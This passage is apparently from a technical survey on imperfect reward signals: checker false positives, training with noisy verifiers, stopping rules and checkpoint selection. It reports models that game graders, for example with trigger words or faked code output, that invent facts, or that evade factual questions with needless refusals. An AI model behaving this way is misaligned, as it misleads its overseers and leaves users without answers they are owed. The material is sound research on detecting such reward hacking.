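The checker is the same on attempt 30 as on attempt 1, but hard problems make up a larger share of those that haven't yet passed. An attempt at an easy problem passes 21.6% of the time, and 93% of those passes are correct. An attempt at a hard problem passes 3% of the time, and two-thirds of those passes are wrong. After nine attempts, 11% of the easy problems still haven't passed, compared with 76% of the hard ones.

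For a single problem, let p be the chance that an attempt is correct. An attempt then passes with probability s = p + f·(1−p), and the chance of ending up with a correct answer within N attempts is

S(N) = (p/s) · (1 − (1−s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and p/s is the share of passing answers that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a version that also covers false negatives. More attempts bring S(N) closer to p/s but never above it. In the example, average accuracy rises from 10.5% with one attempt to 56% with 30, with a ceiling of 63%. Over the same range, the share of problems that receive a wrong answer rises from 2% to 24%, and with more attempts it eventually reaches 37%.

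Real problem sets are at least as uneven. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### How a cost for wrong answers limits the attempts

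S(N) never falls, so a developer who cares only about accuracy should allow as many attempts as the budget permits. A limit appears when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Let a correct answer be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c. If a first pass on attempt k is correct with probability π, returning it is worth π − c·(1−π) on average. This is positive only if

π > c / (1+c)

Since π falls with every attempt in the example, the developer should stop at the last attempt where the condition holds.

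| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Required chance of being correct | Best number of attempts | Average value there | Average value at 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | no limit | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 14 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 67% | 9 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 0.06 | −0.79 |
| 8 | 89% | 0 | 0 | −2.20 |

These limits arise entirely because some problems are harder than others, and they don't take compute into account. If all problems were equally hard, π would be the same on every attempt, and it would be best to make either no attempts or as many as possible.

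Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in models of that period. They sampled 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and used its original unit tests as the checker. They used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was set high enough, the best limit was zero. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for the models, so the passes that came only after many attempts were mostly on hard tasks, as in the example. The decline was much more gradual for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

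They also showed that retries cannot always make up for a weaker model. If a strong model's first answers are correct more often than a weak model's *passing* answers, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it gets. Several models fell short of GPT-4o in this way. Some of the false positives may be debatable, since the task descriptions are often ambiguous about unusual inputs such as an empty list.

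An older result looks similar but has a different cause. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe et al. (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model to estimate whether a solution was correct, then returned the highest-rated solution. Accuracy on school mathematics improved up to 400 samples per problem and then declined, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. With a fixed pass mark, the share of passing solutions that are correct stays constant for each problem as n grows, but choosing the highest-rated solution in effect raises the pass mark, and accuracy can fall, as with the graded reward models in earlier sections.

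### What the average false-positive rate leaves out

Two checkers with the same f can have very different accuracy ceilings. Suppose the checker passes 20% of wrong answers on one problem in ten and none on the rest, instead of 2% on every problem. With unlimited attempts, accuracy in the example then approaches 93% instead of 63%. Retries are safe on nine problems in ten because any answer that passes is correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the errors they measured, so a developer may gain more from repairing those tests than from lowering the attempt limit for every task.

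The rate also depends on which model writes the answers. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have less trustworthy passes, because that finding concerns the share of passing answers that are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 5% of its passes are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% of its passes are wrong.

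Running the checker again helps only if its mistakes vary. Iyengar studied eight language-model judges of mathematics answers and found that at least six accepted a third of the wrong ones. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Final accuracy barely changed. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA exam questions, where using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the model had 64 attempts.

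### Training against random errors

Reinforcement learning applies the checker's verdicts over hundreds of training steps. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward beats the average for its group of answers to the same problem. Suppose the checker's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference is

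J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive from this that training should improve the model if J is above zero, leave it drifting if J is zero, and make it worse if J is below zero. They tested the prediction by adding random errors to unit tests while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%.

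| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The reversal below zero is clear. The theory also predicts that noise above the threshold only slows learning, so the noisy runs would eventually reach the same accuracy with longer training. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it ended after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

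False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, but this may depend on how good the model already is. In the theory, learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a problem the model solves 13% of the time, learning is therefore more than twice as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. The order reverses for a problem it solves 87% of the time.

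With a KL penalty, the model should instead settle where the push from the rewards balances the pull toward the reference model. A smaller J weakens that push, so noise lowers the final accuracy too, and longer training doesn't remove the loss.

In other experiments, a good deal of random noise lowered scores only slightly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they randomly decided whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of answers. Average test scores stayed within one percentage point of training without added noise at reversal rates up to 20%, were about two points below it at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The researchers state that these results don't establish a general threshold, and at 20% the confidence interval included a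 loss of 2.9 points.

The same amount of noise did more damage when it flipped verdicts on individual answers than when it flipped whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses its update, and at this rate nine correct updates outweigh each reversed one. Flipping individual verdicts also distorts the group average that GRPO compares the other answers with.

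Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies and show how much models vary in their tolerance of checker errors. In one study, a Qwen model trained with 40% of questions flipped reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%, even though J was positive (0.4). In another study, which used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

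### Errors a model can learn to produce

Many real checkers look safe by this measure. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based answer matcher with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives (J = 0.90), and a language-model judge with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives (J = 0.50). However, real errors often depend on features of the answer, such as its format or wording, and a model can learn to produce those features.

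In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. They then made the checker pass any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

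An answer with the trigger word always earns the reward, while an honest attempt earns it only when it is right, which was about 20% of the time at the start. Once nearly every answer contains the word, the false-positive rate approaches 100%, J approaches zero, and the rewards no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy then depends on what else the model learned as it learned to use the word. The researchers found that frequent phrases led to collapse when they tended to appear in wrong answers and to a plateau when they tended to appear in right ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually disappeared.

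The initial false-positive rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the checker passed any answer close enough to the correct number. When it passed near misses on only one side of the correct number, the initial rate was lower but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to miss in a consistent direction.

Learnable false negatives did less harm than false positives. When the checker failed every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Using a correct checker on one step in ten was enough to delay most runs that would otherwise have plateaued, rather than stall them, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

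Language-model judges have produced similar failures without planted triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". They also describe an experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Some persistent errors can't be exploited with any such general trick. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 coding tasks, using either their original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, yet accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the larger test sets. The share of false positives did not grow during training. The model already wrote the wrong programs that passed before it was trained, and each exploited a gap in one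 task's tests, so the model probably learned little from them that applied to other tasks. The experiments used small models and short runs, so a stronger model might still find something to exploit.

Wrong answer keys are also persistent, and they can do more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct answers in training data that earlier work had described as 100% wrong. After they removed these, training on wrong keys left mathematics performance 8–10% below training on correct ones. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so this result is consistent with the tolerance for random flips.

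Real checker errors also cluster by problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same problem, although differences in difficulty may explain part of it. Results from Plesner and colleagues suggest that clustering is fairly harmless when the errors are redrawn each time, but the team did not test persistent clusters.

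### Setting an attempt limit

A measured false-positive rate does support a simple limit for repeated attempts. Each attempt returns a wrong answer with probability at most f, so N attempts do so with probability at most N·f. If the developer will accept wrong answers on at most a share ε of problems, a safe limit is

N ≤ ε / f

With ε = 10% and f = 2%, this allows five attempts. In the opening example, five attempts give a wrong answer on 7.3% of problems. The limit holds for any mix of difficulties, even if the checker's errors are correlated, as long as f was measured on the same model and kind of problem.

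The developer should use an upper estimate of f. If a careful review of 300 wrong answers finds none that passed the checker, the 95% upper limit on f is still about 1%, which allows ten attempts at ε = 10%. Allowing 100 attempts would require about 3,000 wrong answers with no false positives.

The rule is cautious for large N, and it doesn't account for the value of correct answers. With a labelled pilot, the developer can instead record what share of first passes at each attempt number are correct, and stop when that share drops below c/(1+c). Iyengar used pilots, typically of 32 samples per task, to choose models, sample counts and checking methods together. On unseen tasks, the best version of the method came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

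Both limits assume fresh attempts by an unchanged model. An agent that sees which tests failed and revises its code can raise f from one attempt to the next. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an attacker found a wrong patch that passed for 18.4% of software tasks with one attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. Developers should therefore measure f on revised answers if the agent will be allowed to revise. f doesn't give a comparable limit on the number of training steps, because the model can learn to raise f during training.

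## Stopping a training run before the proxy misleads it

Developers need a rule for deciding, partway through a training run, whether to continue. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that guarantees true quality won't fall, as long as the developer can put an upper limit on how much the proxy differs from it.

### The angle rule

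In reinforcement learning, a policy (the model in training) chooses an action in each state it reaches. Its *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and a policy's reward increases as its occupancy measure moves further in that direction.

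The angle θ between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how unreliable the proxy is. Both directions leave out any part of the reward that no policy can affect. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Below 90 degrees, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises true reward.

Training can't keep moving in a straight line, because not every occupancy measure is possible. For example, no action can have a frequency below zero, and how often a policy reaches a state depends on its earlier actions. The possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid, and training eventually reaches one of its faces, perhaps because the policy has stopped using some action. After that, the proxy can rise only if training moves along the face, which may lower the true reward.

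Suppose the face turns the path by an angle φ from the proxy's direction. The proxy now rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward's direction could lie up to θ away on the other side, so it could be φ + θ away from the path. If that sum exceeds 90 degrees, true reward falls. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, which gives the rule. Stop before the first step where

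(gain in proxy reward) / (distance between old and new occupancy measures) < sin θ · (size of the proxy reward)

The size of the proxy reward is its length as a vector, which is also the fastest rate at which it can rise. The formula follows the paper's Corollary 1. The inequality in the printed pseudocode appears to be reversed. As printed, training would continue only while the proxy was rising slowly.

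The table gives the lowest rate at which true reward could be changing, as a fraction of its own maximum, for three rates of proxy gain.

| Largest possible angle θ | Threshold, sin θ | Proxy gain at 1.0 of maximum | At 0.8 | At 0.45 | Rule stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | +0.98 | +0.68 | +0.29 | none of these |
| 30° | 0.50 | +0.87 | +0.39 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.50 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.8 |

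The rule guards against the worst case, so it can stop a run while true reward is still rising. With θ = 60° and the proxy rising at 0.8 of its maximum rate, the rule stops training because true reward could be falling at 0.12 of its maximum rate. But true reward could also be rising at 0.92 of that rate.

If training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the rate of proxy gain never increases along the path. In that case, the stopping rule picks the point with the best worst-case true reward. If the rate does increase again later, true reward still can't fall before training stops, but a later stopping point might have been better.

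### What the guarantee cost in tests

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grid mazes and a walk along a cliff edge. They made proxies at a range of angles to the true reward by blending it with an unrelated reward in different proportions. True reward fell as optimization pressure increased in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points. With the rule, it fell in none, although numerical errors left 320 cases without a result.

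Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. In randomly generated environments, where the average loss was 10%, half of the cases lost about 0.1% or less, while in the cliff environment the typical loss was over 40%. In about four cases out of five, true reward would not have dropped, so any reward lost by stopping early brought no benefit. Where there was a drop, a rough linear fit suggests that stopping early helped only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the full range of true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

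These tests also favoured the rule, because the researchers had constructed both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. If a developer assumes 10° when the true angle is 60°, training continues at proxy gain rates of 0.8 and 0.45, where true reward could be falling. In the worst case, the decline is as large as with no stopping rule. Overestimating the angle only makes training stop too soon.

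### Why language models need other signals

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from samples, but for a language model, the sampling noise would be much larger than the change from one training step to the next. A state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an answer can open with 10^15 different three-token sequences, so two batches of long answers would almost never contain the same text.

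KL divergence is easier to measure, but it can't simply replace distance in the formula. When scores are normally distributed, the ideal KL-penalized model gains proxy score in proportion to √KL. The gain per unit of √KL would then be constant, so the rule would never stop training.

The angle is just as hard to obtain. If a whole answer counts as one action, cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible answers, weighted equally. Nearly all of these answers are gibberish. A developer could measure the correlation on the reference model's ordinary answers, but a value of 0.9 there wouldn't determine θ.

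### Watching an independent measure of quality

Developers of language models can instead monitor a measure of quality that training doesn't optimize. The Anthropic experiment split human preference data in half and trained a preference model on each half. Lambert reports that after about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the preference model used for training no longer came with higher scores from the other. This method needs no new labels during the run.

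Stopping at the right step can make a large difference to a model's quality. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, which used a fine-tuned judge that reasoned before its verdict, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the earlier model's story about 85% of the time. A writer trained with the same judge before the judge was fine-tuned had a rating of 542 at step 460, so a developer who compared only the final models would have concluded that fine-tuning the judge did harm. Across eight matched settings, writers lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict.

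To act on such a curve, a developer needs a saved copy of the model from the chosen step. The surviving training script from that project evaluated the writer every 10 steps but saved its weights only every 50, so a developer who wanted the model from step 320 would have had to use the one from step 300 or 350.

Sometimes the gold score levels off instead of declining. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps with a KL penalty, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. Across all the main runs, it ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers credit the penalty, which fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty can act like early stopping. Stopping at the peak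 would have saved compute but hardly improved the gold score.

The average stayed flat despite serious changes in the models' behaviour. Models trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Models trained against the other proxy learned to avoid factual questions, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. In the most extreme case, the share of plain factual questions the model answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. A developer watching the gold score on ordinary prompts would have had no reason to stop training, so separate tests for invented facts and evasive answers are needed as well.

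A limit on KL divergence would be simpler to apply, but none of these results shows what the limit should be. Raychev and colleagues say their partial KL records don't establish a safe threshold. The legal-question run from the first section collapsed before even a strict limit would have stopped it.

### Stopping automatically when scores fall

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, used simulated training curves to test a rule that automatically stops a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out quality score and keeps the best checkpoint (saved version of the model). In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it improved until the end.

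| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing runs it stopped | Healthy runs it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in held-out quality | 99% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38% | 25% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 65% |

Training loss is a poor signal for when to stop because it levels off at about the same time in overoptimizing and healthy runs. The EvalStop rule did worse as the quality scores became noisier. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with declines in quality of 0.10 to 0.30, the rule stopped 89% of overoptimizing runs and 7% of healthy ones. At 0.12, it stopped 70% and 14%.

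The simulation left out the plateau that Wang and colleagues observed. If quality isn't changing and each measurement has independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Over six evaluations, roughly the number in each simulated run, the rule has a 52% chance of stopping the run because of noise alone. Over 20 evaluations, the chance is 97%. Stopping on a plateau does little harm if quality would never have improved again, but the rule would also interrupt runs that were improving slowly. Evaluating more often catches real declines sooner but makes the change between evaluations smaller relative to the noise. A developer who evaluates every few steps should therefore require a decline larger than the measurement error.

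### Signs that the model is exploiting the proxy

Other methods look for exploitation directly. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and keeps mainly what helps predict human preferences. They then measured how far each new answer's numbers lie from those of the reference model's answers. An answer counts as an outlier if fewer than, say, 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far away. A rising share of outliers during training is a warning sign of exploitation.

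When this warning was used to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model against a standard reward model, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers more often than those from an unstopped run or a run with a hand-tuned KL penalty. The comparison covers only final results, so it shows that stopping helped, but not how close the stop came to the peak. The failures GPT-4 labelled in the supporting experiments were also fairly obvious, namely repetition, needless refusals and wandering off topic. The reward model might process a well-written answer with an invented fact just as it would an ordinary answer.

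Asking a model directly what the proxy grader will accept might reveal a risk before the scores do. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied coding models and found visible exploitation only after a model's answers showed that it had learned to predict what the grader would accept. This test can also raise false alarms, since safety training seemed to suppress exploitation in some models that understood the grader well.

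In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict a model's danger point before training begins, defined as the first step at which at least half of its outputs exploit a loophole. For each coding problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. It draws simulated answers and updates the probabilities as training would, using a rule learned from earlier runs. The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the danger point for eight new training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model.

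The simulator's predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs of the same recipe was off by 23.5%, because the step varies a lot between repeated runs. A model's initial exploitation rate predicted the step poorly, and some models that exploited loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach 50%. Using the simulator to reorder the training problems let models train about 97% longer before exploitation took over.

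A developer wants to stop before an unlucky run goes wrong, so the early end of the range matters more than the median when setting a stopping point. The simulator was only slightly better than five real runs at estimating the step by which the earliest fifth of runs reach the threshold, with an error score of 7.9% compared with 8.3%. The 50% threshold is also very late, because many outputs are already exploits by then and true quality may have peaked much earlier. The method depends on a detector that recognizes the exploits, and a developer with a reliable detector could instead track their frequency during training.

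### Choosing the best checkpoint is also optimization

Developers often let a run finish, score the saved checkpoints and keep the one that scores highest. This is best-of-n with checkpoints in place of answers, and it has the same weakness of selecting partly for lucky measurement error.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1 point. The highest score will overstate its checkpoint's quality by 1.54 points on average, so selecting that checkpoint will look like progress even though it is no better than the others. With 60 checkpoints, the average overestimate rises to about 2.3 points.

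If the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula. When true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, the measurement error is e, and κ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws,

overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

Here are the results for ten checkpoints with an error of 1 point:

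| True spread between checkpoints (s) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The overstatement can be much larger with small test sets. Hu and Tang let models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better. With 16 test items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points above accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Checkpoint selection has the same statistical problem, although these loops selected instructions and reused the same items many times.

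A lucky score also distorts later decisions. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that when a new model is compared with a selected one on the same items, it has to beat an inflated score, which makes false upgrades less likely. The same effect hurts a developer who stops training after a while without a new best score, because one lucky early checkpoint can lead them to stop a run that was still improving.

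Selecting a checkpoint may gain very little when the checkpoints are similar. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 60 training runs on mathematics. Increasing the selection set from 32 examples to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, but it still beat the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). These models learned from example solutions, so there was no reward model to exploit. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The step-145 checkpoint, which did best on the training team's validation tasks, succeeded on 61.2% of a larger set of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the final checkpoint at step 150. Selection helps much more in a run like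 the story writer's, which lost 302 rating points after its peak.

A small test set can sometimes be enough to choose a checkpoint. In *Scoring What Matters* (2026), the checkpoint chosen on 64 prompts was also the best on 64 separate prompts in 71 of 72 cases, though all 72 came from three training seeds.

The simplest protection is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its quality on another. This makes the reported score unbiased, but it doesn't improve the choice or make the score precise. In Hu and Tang's experiments, estimates from 64 fresh items were still off by about 6 points. The simultaneous confidence bounds from the section on measured outcomes can also guard against a checkpoint that scored highest by luck.

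Smoothing the scores also helps distinguish a real peak, which usually spans several neighbouring checkpoints, from a single lucky score. Wang and colleagues located their peaks on a smoothed curve for this reason, and Raychev and colleagues reported the average score of each run's five best checkpoints as well as the highest score. For their best 4-billion-parameter writer, that average was 89 points below the peak.

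Another approach is to prefer the earliest checkpoint among those that score about equally well, since it has had the least optimization. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, decided before its pilot runs to take the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best. No checkpoint met all the eligibility conditions, so it waived one about false claims regarding the model's identity. Fixing the rule in advance at least made this exception visible, but the released model still makes such claims.

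None of these safeguards corrects a flawed judge. *PragReST* (2026) selects checkpoints by scoring them on new examples with the same judge that supplied the training reward. That score can reveal overfitting but not overoptimization. *RLPF* (2026) selects the checkpoint where the smoothed training reward peaks, which is easier to justify because that reward measures whether programs work and how fast they run.

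People could judge the checkpoints instead, but none of the methods described here uses held-out human ratings to stop a run, and cost is a likely reason. Near a win rate of 50%, reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,500 comparisons per checkpoint, or 25,000 for ten checkpoints. A developer could spend far less by using a stronger judge to narrow the choice to two checkpoints, one early and one late, and having people compare those directly. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would be 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect the story writer's decline easily but too large to detect a difference of a point or two.

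## Which tests of a reward signal predict how much optimization it survives

Every rule for setting optimization pressure needs an estimate of the proxy's reliability. The easiest to get is accuracy on preference pairs, which developers usually already have from training reward models. If the proxy score represents the probability that an answer is right, they can also check its *calibration* by testing whether roughly 90% of the answers that score about 0.9 are right. On questions with known answers, they can draw a *best-of-k curve*, which shows how often the highest-scoring of k answers is right as k grows (k plays the same role as n). They can also check whether several reward models disagree on the same answers, which takes no labels but misses any error that the models share. Finally, they can optimize against the proxy and have people judge the results, which is the most direct test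 but also the most expensive.

### Two signals with the same accuracy

Suppose two reward models each rank answers correctly, except that each reverses the order within one block containing half of all answers. The block is the middle half of the quality range for the first model and the top half for the second. Two randomly chosen answers both fall inside the block a quarter of the time, so each model has 75% accuracy. The two models also have the same rank correlation with true quality. The table shows the average quality of the answers each model picks under best-of-n when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

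| Samples (n) | Perfect proxy | Errors among average answers | Errors among top answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Reward errors among average answers reduce quality slightly at small n and hardly at all from 16 samples on. With errors among the top answers, quality peaks at 3 or 4 samples and then falls back to the level of a single draw.

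*Chasing the Tail* makes a similar comparison for training with a KL penalty, reversing the order of either the best or the worst outputs. The KL divergence is the same in both cases for a given β. Errors in ranking the best outputs can look harmless at small KL divergences, but they make the win rate collapse as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% of outputs correctly performs almost as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergences.

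The size of a proxy's largest error is also a poor predictor of how much optimization the proxy survives. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes two proxies that both have a maximum error of 0.9. One overrates rare outputs, and best-of-n raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 before it falls toward 0.10. The other overrates a common output, and the true reward falls from the start.

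For right-or-wrong tasks, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly where the trouble begins. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions, and right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n = exp( gap² / (2·(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

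where the gap is the difference between the average scores and each σ is a standard deviation. Pair accuracy depends on the gap and on σ_wrong² + σ_right², so it can stay fixed while n changes enormously. With a gap of 1.5, all three reward models below have 86% accuracy.

| σ for wrong answers | σ for right answers | Samples at which wrong answers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.89 | about 90 billion |
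| 1.2 | 0.75 | about 250 |
| 1.3 | 0.56 | about 8 |

A developer could estimate both spreads from a few hundred labelled answers. But a small error in either estimate changes the result by orders of magnitude, and the formula relies on the scores being normally distributed far into the tail.

### An early test against human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried to link reward-model tests to results after training. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with another of the 16 and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

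The best predictor of the resulting ratings was accuracy on a separate set of human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weaker categories, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one of them. Scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. Because there were so few reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and task, which makes it more likely that the best predictor came out on top by chance.

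Even in this experiment, training with a more accurate reward model could produce a worse chatbot. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 picked the right answer over a wrong one 63% of the time across five kinds of task, compared with 60% for the 7-billion version. But the chatbot trained with the larger version was rated 1173, below the 1204 of the chatbot trained with the smaller one and slightly below Llama's 1178 before this training.

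Frick and colleagues also plotted best-of-k curves with up to 32 answers per question. The curves showed overoptimization for many reward models on MBPP Plus, a set of coding problems. Measures from these curves predicted the Arena ratings less well than accuracy did, but DPO is a weak test of them because it trained on a fixed set of answers, so the model had little opportunity to find new outputs that the reward model overrated. The researchers suggest that the curves may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

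### Predicting best-of-n

Later benchmarks predict best-of-n performance well, at least under mild optimization pressure. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven other tests, where each model was used to choose among 16 answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-n gains on code and mathematics.

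However, best-of-16 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats. The result helps a developer choose a reward model for best-of-16, but not predict whether it would survive best-of-1,000.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, applied more optimization pressure by drawing 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. They fitted the 2022 best-of-n formula to both the proxy score and true quality. Their measure, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-quality curve. Across 14 reward models, γ was closely related to accuracy under best-of-64, both on the same problems and on a separate Chinese exam. γ doesn't show where true quality peaks, because a large value can mean that quality fell or that it only rose more slowly than the proxy score.

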